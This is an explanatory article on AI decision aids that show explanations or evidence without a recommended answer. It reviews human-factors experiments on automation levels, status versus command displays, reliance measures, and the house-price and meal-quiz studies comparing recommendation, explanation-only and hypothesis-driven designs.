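# Explanation-only AI aids: showing reasons or evidence without a recommended answer

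## Aids that inform and aids that recommend

A decision aid is a tool, today usually software, that helps a person judge or choose something, such as what disease a patient has, what a house will sell for, or which repair a failing machine needs. Aids built on machine learning usually give an answer, and designers often add an explanation, meaning the features or reasons that favoured that answer. An explanation-only aid shows the explanation but hides the answer, so users must reach their own. Advocates hope that people will then think about evidence they would have skipped if given a recommendation to accept or ignore. The idea has a precedent in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, where researchers in the 1990s and 2000s compared automation that organised information for pilots and operators with automation that told them what to do.

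A user sees pictures and descriptions of two meals and has to pick the one with more fat. Without an aid, she relies on what she knows about food. An aid that gives a recommendation with an explanation might say, "Choose the left one, because avocados are a significant source of fat." An explanation-only aid would say just "Avocados are a significant source of fat." The user would then have to notice that the left meal contains avocado and decide whether that gives it more fat than the right one. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, put questions of this kind to about a thousand people. Both kinds of aid immediately improved people's answers, but only the explanation-only aid left them knowing more afterwards.

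### Four stages of automation

The standard vocabulary for what an aid takes over from its user comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, because automation changes what the human does rather than simply replacing it. Their model splits the handling of a situation into four stages: information acquisition (gathering and registering data), information analysis (combining the data to infer the state of the world), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it).

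*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared different levels of automated help in a simulator study with 56 engineering students. The students monitored the life-support system of a remote space capsule, in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. One group worked by hand. When an alarm came on, they checked tank readings, flow meters and history graphs until they found the cause. A second group had an aid that only named the fault, so automation went no further than information analysis. The third group's aid also listed the steps to take, which is help with decision selection. The fourth group's aid did both and carried out the steps once the operator had confirmed them.

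Each stage can be automated to different degrees, on a ten-point scale from complete control by the user to complete control by the machine. At level 4, the machine suggests one alternative and the person decides whether to take it. A cockpit alarm that plays the words "pull up!" is at this level because it proposes a manoeuvre and leaves the flying to the pilot. Many recent AI systems are also at level 4. The systems that the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) places there analysed the data from end to end, and users could only agree or disagree with a recommendation. None of the studies behind these systems had investigated whether users wanted a recommendation.

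Information automation gathers, filters or integrates data for a person, at the stages of acquisition and analysis, without recommending a decision. Decision automation recommends, selects or ranks decisions or actions. A system can have a high level of one and none of the other. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a tool for executive coaches that picks out unusual cues in a client's behaviour during a session. The paper rates the tool at level 10 for acquisition and analysis and at level 1, meaning no automation, for every later stage. The coach decides what the cue means and whether to ask the client another question about it.

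With decision automation, the user's job is to comply or not, so if she trusts a faulty aid too much, she adopts its error. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) argues that decision automation therefore depends more on well-judged trust than automation that gathers or analyzes information does. Automation of those earlier stages can improve on unaided performance even when it is only 70% reliable.

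On this scheme an explanation-only aid looks like information automation, because it supplies material and leaves the person to work out the answer. How much work that leaves depends on the task. A capsule operator whose aid reports a leaking valve already has the diagnosis and needs only the right repair. In the meal quiz, the diagnosis is the entire task. Information analysis is supposed to produce statements about the state of the world, such as "the left meal has more fat", and "choose the left one" only turns that statement into an instruction. Hiding the recommendation therefore hides the result of the analysis too. Because an explanation-only aid tends to leave its user with more work than the information automation in the older experiments did, the findings of those experiments do not apply directly.

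### Status displays and model explanations

The two kinds of aid also differ in what they describe. A status display reports measured or estimated facts about the situation, and it misleads when the measurement or estimate is wrong. If the quiz had printed the grams of fat under each meal, 31 on the left and 12 on the right, that would be a status display, even though the figures would be enough to answer the question. A model explanation describes what led the model to an answer it has already computed.

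Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that the user of a system that explains itself is reasoning about two things. A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis wants to know what caused the patient's symptoms and what caused the machine to produce that diagnosis. A status display helps her with the symptoms, while an explanation of the model helps her understand the machine, and helps with the patient only to the extent that the model's reasons are good medical reasons.

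An explanation is also selective. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" would still be true if the right-hand plate held fried cheese that the model had overlooked. Gajos and Mamykina used what philosophers call contrastive explanations, which give only the reasons for choosing one option over the other. These are short, and people mostly explain things to each other this way, but they leave out any evidence for the other option. Miller regards contrastive explanation as a process of persuasion because it gives the evidence for the machine's answer and against the others.

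Some experimental evidence gives reason to take the worry seriously. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw a model's prediction either alone or with an explanation written out word by word. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory and participants could see the prediction throughout, so it shows at most that an explanation can persuade people to accept an answer they have already been shown.

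Miller thinks that an aid that withholds its recommendation still gives reasons that concern only its own choice. He compares it to a friend called Bluster, who always announces an opinion and then justifies it, except that this Bluster pauses first. He would replace such aids with a hypothesis-driven aid, or "evaluative AI", which shows evidence for and against every possible answer and recommends none. In his example of diagnosing a skin lesion, the aid lists the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for one type of cancer, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

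Selective explanations vary widely in how much they reveal of the hidden answer. When only one of two plates contains avocado, an explanation that mentions the avocado is close to a recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested an explanation-only aid that reveals much less. Participants judged whether a house would sell at a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of the house and how strongly each counted for or against the model's prediction, but not the prediction itself. A plus sign beside the house's age meant that the age favoured the hidden prediction, and participants still had to work out which of the three prices that was.

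The plus and minus signs stood for weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more probable a feature is if an answer is true than if it is false:

$$W(A, f) = \log\left(\frac{P(f \mid A)}{P(f \mid \text{not } A)}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, "not $A$" stands for all the other answers together, and $f$ is the feature. If solid construction were four times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, seeing it would add log 4 (about 1.4 in natural logarithms) to the case for "high". A negative value counts against the answer, and zero means the feature makes no difference.

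In this scheme, a model can add up the weights for each answer and, when all the answers are equally likely beforehand, predict the one with the largest total. The explanation is then the reasoning the model used. Most models don't work that way, so an explanation may misstate what they did. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate each feature's importance by altering or leaving out inputs and recording how the output changes, and these estimates can be wrong. A language model's written reasons are generated text and are not guaranteed to describe the computation behind its answer.

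The avocado sentence avoids this problem, but in a way that makes the design look better than it otherwise would. Gajos and Mamykina simulated their "Meal Assistant" and made its recommendation correct every time, so there was no model whose reasoning the sentence could misdescribe. The sentence was a plain fact about food presented as a machine's explanation. That makes it more like a status display than most explanations from working models are, which is a reason to be careful about extending the results to those explanations.

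### Thinking, learning and deciding

Whether an aid should hide the answer depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: does hiding it make people think, do they learn, and do they make worse decisions than they would with a recommendation?

In this literature, thinking means cognitive engagement, the effortful processing of the information an aid gives, as opposed to accepting or ignoring it. Learning means incidental learning, knowledge gained as a by-product of doing a task. Researchers measure it by removing the aid and testing people again, for instance with a different pair of meals that requires the same fact about avocados. The basic measure for decisions is the immediate benefit, the improvement while the aid is present. This benefit depends on what the aid is compared with. An explanation can lead to better decisions than no aid but worse ones than a recommendation alone,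 particularly when the model is better at the task than the person.

These outcomes do not always occur together. A user may match the word "avocado" to the plate with the avocado on it and answer correctly with little thought. Another may think hard about the weights for a house and learn nothing new about house prices. Engagement is also the hardest of the three to observe. Gajos and Mamykina inferred it from how much people learned, because the existing instruments for measuring it suit courses of study better than brief tasks. The same numbers therefore support both their claim that people thought harder and their claim that people learned more.

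How well people decide with an aid depends a good deal on what they do when the model is wrong. Two standard measures of reliance are over-reliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that the person repeats, and under-reliance, the share of its right answers that the person departs from. If a model judges 100 houses and gets 80 right, a user who repeats 8 of its 20 wrong answers and departs from 20 of its 80 right ones has an over-reliance of 40% and an under-reliance of 25%. It is easy to improve one figure while worsening the other, since a user who ignores the aid will repeat few of its mistakes but lose much of its help.

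In ordinary use, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" suggest something more active than agreeing or disagreeing with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The percentages only approximate this, because the user might have misjudged 5 of the 8 houses in the example without any aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a person over-relies only if her own first answer was right and she changed it after receiving wrong advice. If her first answer already matched the advice, the outcome doesn't show whether she relied on it.

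The difficulty is worse with an explanation-only aid, because the user sees no advice to accept or reject. The over-reliance figure then measures how often she agrees with a wrong answer she never saw, and the under-reliance figure measures how often she disagrees with a right one. She may agree with a wrong answer because a one-sided explanation led her to the model's mistake, or because she and the model find the same houses hard to price. To distinguish these causes, an experiment needs either her answer from before she saw the explanation or a group of people who worked without any aid.

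## Classic experiments on status displays and recommendations

Human factors researchers who compared information automation with decision automation mostly wanted to know which did less damage when it was wrong. In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft using an imperfect aid. Some participants saw only status information, which was the aid's identification of the aircraft. Others saw a recommendation about what to do, and others saw both. The aid's errors hurt performance least among participants who saw only status information.

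One plausible explanation is that status information leaves a step between reading the display and acting. Someone who reads "hostile" still has to decide whether to fire and may look at other evidence while deciding, whereas someone who reads "engage" can follow the recommendation.

### Pilots, ice and wrong advice

A later experiment tested the same question with airline pilots. Ice can cause a stall by building up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. The recoveries are nearly opposite, since a pilot lowers the nose after a wing stall and raises it after a tailplane stall. Pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, yet when Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, 93% of the 386 who replied named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice.

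Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with icing. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced-up aircraft. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and nowhere in four. One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that showed what to do, and the third had no aid. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

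When the information was accurate, pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots without one. When it was inaccurate, both aided groups did worse than the unaided group. The loss was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

The status display was safer than the command display, but when it was wrong it was still worse than no display. This is partly because the display gives the pilot a diagnosis. If it reports tailplane ice when the ice is on the wings, a well-trained pilot will carry out the recovery for tailplane ice. Manzey and colleagues, reviewing the experiment, attribute most of the harm to pilots who followed the aid even though what they could feel through the aircraft contradicted it.

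Published accounts differ on what the command display showed. Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, say it gave the response, while Manzey and colleagues say it also gave the icing condition. If Manzey and colleagues are right, the extra harm came from adding a recommendation to the same status information. If not, the command pilots also lacked a diagnosis that they could have checked against the shaking of the controls.

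Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, using the same data, thought a command display might be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They favoured the status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

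### Reliability and checking

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how often the aid was right. Their 18 participants made decisions in a simulated military command-and-control task with one form of information automation, with three forms of decision automation, or without support. The strongest form of decision automation named the single best option. Accurate support of every kind improved performance. When the aid was more reliable, its failures reduced accuracy more under all three forms of decision automation than under information automation. When it was less reliable, its failures reduced accuracy under both kinds of automation.

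The advantage of information automation in this experiment appeared with the aid that was usually right, which is also the aid people have most reason to stop checking. The experiment therefore does not show that information automation is safe when it fails.

The result also qualifies the rule of thumb that information automation helps even when it is only 70% reliable, because that rule concerns averages over right and wrong cases. An aid that is right 70% of the time helps on average if the average loss on a wrong case is less than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the average gain on a right one. Averaging is a sensible way to judge an aid in the meal quiz, but much less so in a cockpit, where slightly smoother approaches, however many, don't make up for a crash.

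In Manzey and colleagues' space capsule simulator, operators accepted wrong diagnoses without enough checking, and it made no difference whether the aid only named the fault or did more. They could have checked most diagnoses by opening two to four readings on the screen.

In earlier experiments with a similar simulated life-support system, which Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them had not checked the necessary readings, and the habit was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail in training. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, checking did not always help. Some people opened the contradictory readings but discounted them, and others seemed to look at the readings without taking them in.

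The difficulty of different parts of the task may help explain why the capsule and cockpit results differ. In the capsule, the hard part was finding the fault, and every aid did that for the operator. A wrong diagnosis could therefore mislead people equally with or without a list of repairs. Withholding a recommendation probably makes little difference when the aid has already done everything but an easy last step.

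### Pooling the experiments

By 2014, a group that included Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch had pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They had expected more automation to improve results and reduce workload while it worked, but to make things worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later described this pattern with the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

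The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the group worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the aids by degree of automation, a measure that rises when an aid covers later stages or does more within a stage. They also ranked the results, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. Where there are no ties,

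$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose an experiment compares three aids, ordered from least to most automated, and people do best with the second and worst with the third. Performance rises with automation in one pair of aids and falls in the other two, so tau is −1/3. Tau would be 1 if performance improved at every step and −1 if it fell at every step. The pooled figures are averages of tau across experiments.

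| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Performance by hand after the aid breaks down | 9 | −.34 | 5 negative, 3 at or near zero, 1 positive |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

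Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the system one is responsible for, such as which valves are open. The averages are all in the direction the saying predicts, but only the first is at all consistent. The results for workload and situation awareness are of borderline significance on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction.

The finding most relevant to explanation-only aids came from the group's follow-up analysis of the six experiments that compared support for information analysis with support for choosing or carrying out an action. These included the three comparisons above by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. Across the six, the average tau was +.68 for performance while the aid worked and −.90 for performance after it broke down. The group concluded that the harm is most likely when automation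 moves from informing people to choosing for them.

The −.90 is less reliable than it seems because it averages only two experiments. The other four had no figures for working by hand after a breakdown. Both experiments came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin and used students. In one of them, the capsule experiment, participants had trouble returning to manual work with the aid that carried out the repairs itself. That result is evidence about handing over the action, but it provides little evidence about the smaller step from naming a fault to recommending a repair, which is the step that matters for hiding an answer.

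The meta-analysis also defined failure as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the job unaided. It treated following bad advice from an aid that still seemed to work as a sign of lost situation awareness instead. The −.90 therefore excludes the clearest evidence on wrong recommendations, which comes from the icing simulator and from Rovira and colleagues.

### Students and control rooms

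In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the pooled experiments could not support advice about complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 tested anyone other than students. One tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another used a futuristic scenario that only partly overlapped with its military participants' knowledge. Of the other two, one tested air traffic controllers and the other, by Sarter and Schroeder, tested pilots.

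Jamieson and Skraaning reported the results of these four experiments separately. For performance while the aid worked, tau was 1 for the pilots, zero in two experiments and −.82 in the fourth. Every other figure was zero. They accepted that the pooled results might hold for simple work that students can learn in a few hours, and added that dropping the four experiments would probably make the pattern look stronger.

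*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) then tested the predictions on licensed nuclear operators. They worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with a computerised procedure system that did varying amounts of the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

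Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020. They agreed that the lack of real operators was an obvious drawback of their meta-analysis, and explained that few such data had existed. But they did not agree that the nuclear experiment had tested their prediction, which was about what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. Their best argument is that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close, while the procedure system meant to help the operators kept working. A working aid may well help people manage a broken valve, and more aid may help further.

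They also complained that the measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator may know without knowing what the readings currently show. They added that the study did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after a failure, and that with eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings of how far automation left them "out of the loop" followed the predicted trend, though Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

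Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. Wickens and colleagues considered it an open question whether the prediction holds in real workplaces, which seems right on this evidence. Of the four experiments with non-students, only the one with air traffic controllers had a figure for working by hand after a breakdown, and that figure was zero. The prediction has hardly been tested among professionals, so these experiments don't show that it is wrong for them.

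The dispute does not overturn the icing result. In a realistic simulator, wrong advice from a command display hurt commercial pilots' performance more than a wrong status report did. The experiment's weakness is its small size, with nine pilots per group who each saw only a few wrong displays.

### Was anyone learning?

Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues looked at how well people performed with an aid that was sometimes wrong. They did not take the aid away afterwards and test what participants had learned from using it. Their experiments therefore cannot show that information-only automation keeps users learning while recommendations stop them, although people sometimes read this literature that way.

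Performance by hand after a breakdown comes closest to measuring what people learned from the aid. It shows what they can do without the aid, but participants had practised the task before the experiment. Poor performance could mean that a skill had faded, or that the person had lost track of what the system was doing when the aid stopped. Good performance shows that the person kept the skill they already had. Neither result shows whether they learned anything new from the aid.

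The meta-analysis offered the generation effect as an explanation for its boundary between informing and choosing. This effect is a finding from memory research that people remember material better when they have produced it themselves. On this view, an operator who chooses her own actions knows the state of the system better and copes better when the aid stops. This conjecture is reasonable, but none of the pooled figures tests it directly.

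Better evidence comes from navigation aids, where researchers can send people along a route and then ask what they know about the area. Spatial knowledge can include recognising landmarks, knowing the sequence of turns (route knowledge), and knowing how places lie in relation to one another, as on a map (survey knowledge). A moving dot on a map works like a status display, and an arrow showing when to turn is a recommendation.

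In *Getting There and Beyond*, Dey, Karahalios and Fu studied what people learned incidentally about routes and layout while navigating with map-based and video-based interfaces. According to Gajos and Mamykina's summary, both designs showed participants where they were on the map, and one also had arrows recommending when and in which direction to turn. Participants navigated equally well with either design, but those without arrows learned significantly more. Gajos and Mamykina later modelled their own nutrition experiment on this study.

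Gajos and Mamykina note that some other navigation studies found a trade-off, in which the designs that best supported navigation differed from those that best supported learning. However, navigation need not suffer much when the system does less. *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* reports an outdoor experiment in which the system either directed walkers' attention and located them automatically or left some of this to them. Leaving more to the walkers did not change how long they took.

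Navigation aids may also be able to support spatial learning while keeping the arrows. *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* describes the usual step-by-step directions as improving accuracy but reducing spatial knowledge, and its experiment found incidental learning when the instructions were changed. If that is right, part of the trouble with ordinary turn instructions is that they include so little about the surroundings, and adding that information is an alternative to removing the instructions.

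*Motoric Engagement, But Not Decision-making, During Encoding Influences Route Memory* (2024) casts doubt on whether making navigation decisions helps people remember a route. In virtual reality, some participants found their own way, some followed a visual guide while controlling their own movement, and some travelled passively. When asked to reproduce the route from its starting point, both groups that had controlled their own movement remembered it better than the passive group. The researchers concluded that a visual aid does not harm route memory as long as people control their own movement.

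This counts against the idea that Dey and colleagues' participants learned more because they had to choose their own turns. But the two experiments did not test the same knowledge. Reproducing a route takes route knowledge, and Dey and colleagues were also interested in survey knowledge, such as which direction the station is from home. Someone can retrace every turn to the station without knowing that direction.

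## Inferring an answer from an explanation

The user of an explanation-only aid usually has to infer which answer the model's reasons support, because the aid doesn't show it. A pilot whose display reports ice on the tailplane, by contrast, knows what the report means, whether or not it is correct. After reading the explanation and inferring the answer it favours, the user weighs it against the case and her own knowledge, then decides. She can go wrong at any of these steps, and some explanation formats make errors much more likely than others.

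### Where the inference can fail

A user may misread the explanation itself. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, gave ten machine-learning practitioners a tool that showed each feature's weight of evidence as a positive or negative bar. Even after a tutorial of about 40 minutes, some of them confused a negative weight, meaning the feature counts against an answer, with a negative value of the feature, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

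A user may read the display correctly and still not see which answer it supports. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) reports experiments in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by paid workers who had only imagined a stay. The model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, plausibly because people who have only imagined a visit tend to name the city rather than particular places in it. But a reader who knows only that "Chicago" matters could just as sensibly conclude that the writer had been there.

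It can be hard for a user to weigh the explanation against her own knowledge, because she may have needed that knowledge to interpret the explanation. Suppose she sees a plus sign beside a house's age, meaning that the age supports the hidden answer. She believes old houses are cheap, so she infers that the answer is a low price. If she then takes the plus sign as evidence for a low price, she has counted her own opinion twice. The same sign would have appeared if the model had predicted a high price because the house was a period villa.

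A user may also decide without using the explanation, because she can see the case herself, interpreting the explanation takes effort, and nobody can tell whether she used it.

### Facts, highlights and image regions

Formats differ in how much of this work they leave to the user:

| Format | What the user sees | What she must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Domain fact | "Avocados are a significant source of fat" | Which plate has avocado on it |
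| Highlights in one colour | "Chicago" and "my" shaded in a hotel review | Whether each word suggests a genuine review or a fake |
| Highlights coloured by answer | The same words in red, for fake | Little more than a count of the colours |
| Weights for one unnamed answer | A plus beside a house's age, a minus beside its fireplace | Which price the signs refer to |
| Evidence for every answer | The weights for low, medium and high prices | A comparison of the three |

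The avocado fact nearly gives the answer away, whereas highlighting can reveal almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the colours.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used the same hotel reviews and a simple model that classified 87% of them correctly. They shaded the ten words that counted most in the model's prediction, all in blue, so that the shading would not show which answer each word favoured and reveal the prediction. People without an aid got 51.1% right, no better than guessing. Shading helped slightly, while showing the model's answer raised accuracy to 61.9%. Lai and Tan suspected that the slight gain from shading came from three practice reviews. One of these was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

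Lai and colleagues then compared the two kinds of highlight. Every participant first studied a tutorial with ten example reviews and a list of rules, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. With no further help, participants got about 60% right. Highlighting words in one colour made no significant difference. Colouring them red for fake and green for genuine raised accuracy to around 70%, and also showing the model's answer brought no significant further gain.

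The coloured highlights probably worked so well because they made the model's answer easy to infer. In the Chicago review, seven of the ten highlighted words were red. The model adds up the weights of the words to reach its answer, so a reader who counts colours will usually arrive at the same answer without asking why any word matters. Lai and colleagues see the coloured format as a way to keep more of the decision with the person. The person does still take the last step, but we can't tell from accuracy figures whether she reasoned about the review or counted colours.

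They also found that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily produce better explanations. BERT, a neural language model, classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly, compared with 86.3% for the simple model, but people did worse with tutorials and highlights derived from BERT.

With images, the user may also have to work out what the explanation refers to. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. The user selects one of seven diagnoses, and the tool marks regions of the photograph that count for or against it. One version uses 12 named features, such as "irregular streaks" and "blue whitish veil". The other finds recurring visual features on its own and can only number them. It shows five training images that share each feature, and the user has to work out from these what "Feature 3" is. Both versions classified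 lesions nearly as accurately as the neural networks they were built on. The paper didn't test the tool with users, so it doesn't show whether a dermatologist could make sense of an unnamed feature.

### Weights for an unnamed answer

The plus and minus signs in Le and colleagues' house-price experiments stood for weights of evidence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and credit I. J. Good with popularising it. Bayes' rule connects the weights to the probability of an answer. For an answer $A$ and features $f_1, \dots, f_n$ that vary independently of one another, both when $A$ is true and when it is false,

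$$\log\frac{P(A \mid f_1, \dots, f_n)}{P(\text{not } A \mid f_1, \dots, f_n)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(f_i \mid A)}{P(f_i \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The left side is the log odds of $A$ after seeing the features, the first term on the right is the log odds beforehand, and the sum is the total weight of evidence.

Take the answer "low price" and a house that is over fifty years old, with a poor kitchen and a fireplace. The probabilities are invented:

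| Feature | Probability if the price is low | Probability otherwise | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over fifty years old | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +1.10 |
| Poor kitchen | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Fireplace | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The ratios multiply to 3, so this combination of features is three times as probable for a low-priced house as for any other. If the three prices are equally likely beforehand, the odds of "low" start at 1 to 2. The evidence raises the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6.

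If only one house in ten sold at a low price, the same evidence would give odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25, and the chart of weights would look the same. Seven of the ten practitioners in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' study struggled with these starting probabilities in the tutorial. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by building their model from equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses.

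Without the word "low", the user sees a plus beside the house's age, a plus beside its kitchen and a minus beside its fireplace, but nothing that connects these signs with a price. She could correctly guess that old age and a poor kitchen go with a low price, but only from what she already knew about houses. A user without that knowledge, who needs the aid most, could not use the signs.

The instructions in Le and colleagues' experiment show the same loss. Everyone saw a sample chart in which a house's age, location and kitchen counted for an answer, while its construction, fireplaces and air conditioning counted against it. People with the recommendation read that the first three features supported "low", while people with the explanation-only aid read only that they supported "a hypothesis".

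In one practice question, the explanation-only group saw a chart for a 58-year-old house with average construction and two fireplaces. Every feature counted in favour of the hidden answer, construction and fireplaces most strongly. According to the model solution, the answer couldn't be "high" because average construction would not support a high price so strongly. It couldn't be "low" because age would then have counted more strongly and the fireplaces would have counted against it. That left "medium". Participants had to imagine how the chart would have looked for the other two answers and notice that neither matched the chart they saw.

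### The house-price experiments

In the main experiment, Le and colleagues asked 302 lay participants to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold at a low, medium or high price. For each house, participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six, and participants didn't know how often it was right. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights for it. The explanation-only group saw the same weights without the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group could select each price in turn and see the weights for and against it.

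| Outcome | Recommendation with explanation | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Hiding the prediction cut over-reliance by about 20 percentage points but more than doubled under-reliance. The recommendation group chose the model's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 59% and 54% for the explanation-only group. The explanation-only group agreed with the model less overall and was, if anything, slightly worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The hypothesis-driven group was much better at this, agreeing with 76% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones.

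The experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't show how much of this agreement came from the aids. The model was also wrong unusually often, and its accuracy affects whether the gain from lower over-reliance outweighs the loss from under-reliance.

According to the abstract, the hypothesis-driven aid reduced reliance compared with both other designs. The results support this only for the comparison with the recommendation design. Over-reliance was practically the same with the hypothesis-driven aid (53.3%) as with the explanation-only aid (54.2%, p = 0.946). The hypothesis-driven group agreed with the model more often overall, on about 64% of houses against 56% for the explanation-only group. Its advantage over the explanation-only group was lower under-reliance, meaning that it used the model more when the model was right.

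The abstract also reports an increase in decision accuracy, which refers to the Brier score. This is the average, across houses, of the squared difference between the likelihood a participant gave her answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, so people do well by being confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The hypothesis-driven group scored significantly better than the other two groups, but the difference was small. Someone who always gave her chosen price a likelihood of 50% would score 0.25 whatever the correct answers were, which is better than any group's average.

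The groups took about the same time. In a questionnaire afterwards, the explanation-only group rated its aid significantly worse than the other groups rated theirs on control, preference, mental demand, complexity and trust.

To study how people used the weights, Le and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 95 new participants saw the same houses and explained each answer in writing. They ran this separately because having to give reasons might make people think harder and change their decisions. They classified 1,031 usable responses by whether the person had relied on the model's evidence or only on the features of the house.

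People with the explanation-only aid often ignored the evidence and priced the house from its features. Le and colleagues attribute this to the effort of connecting evidence with an answer the aid didn't name. On ten of the 12 houses, the hypothesis-driven group mentioned the evidence most often. People's written reasons may not be the ones they acted on, but they fit the results of the first experiment well. People who ignored the weights would have had little to help them tell when the model was right. Le and colleagues also suggest that Gajos and Mamykina got better results from explanations alone because facts about food were easier to connect with an answer.

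### Evidence for every answer

Miller had argued for the hypothesis-driven design before these experiments. He contrasts Bluster, the friend who announces an opinion and justifies it, with Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never gives you an answer.

Miller's main argument is that this matches how people reach good decisions. To explain something such as a patient's symptoms, people think of possible causes and look for evidence that would support or rule out each one. Studies suggest that experts use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then test them. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites (Rudolph, 2003), those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions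 came from those who settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

An explanation-only aid gives users little help in testing their own hypotheses. If a doctor suspects melanoma but the aid's hidden answer is a different cancer, the aid shows her evidence about that other cancer, and she may not know which cancer the evidence is about. With a hypothesis-driven aid, she can ask about melanoma directly.

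The house in the worked example shows what she would gain. Suppose that 30% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced houses are over fifty years old, that 40% and 10% have poor kitchens, and that 20% and 60% have fireplaces. These figures average out to the "otherwise" probabilities used above, and they give a set of weights for each price:

| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over fifty years old | +1.10 | −0.15 | −1.50 |
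| Poor kitchen | +0.69 | +0.29 | −1.50 |
| Fireplace | −0.69 | −0.69 | +1.10 |
| Total | +1.10 | −0.56 | −1.91 |

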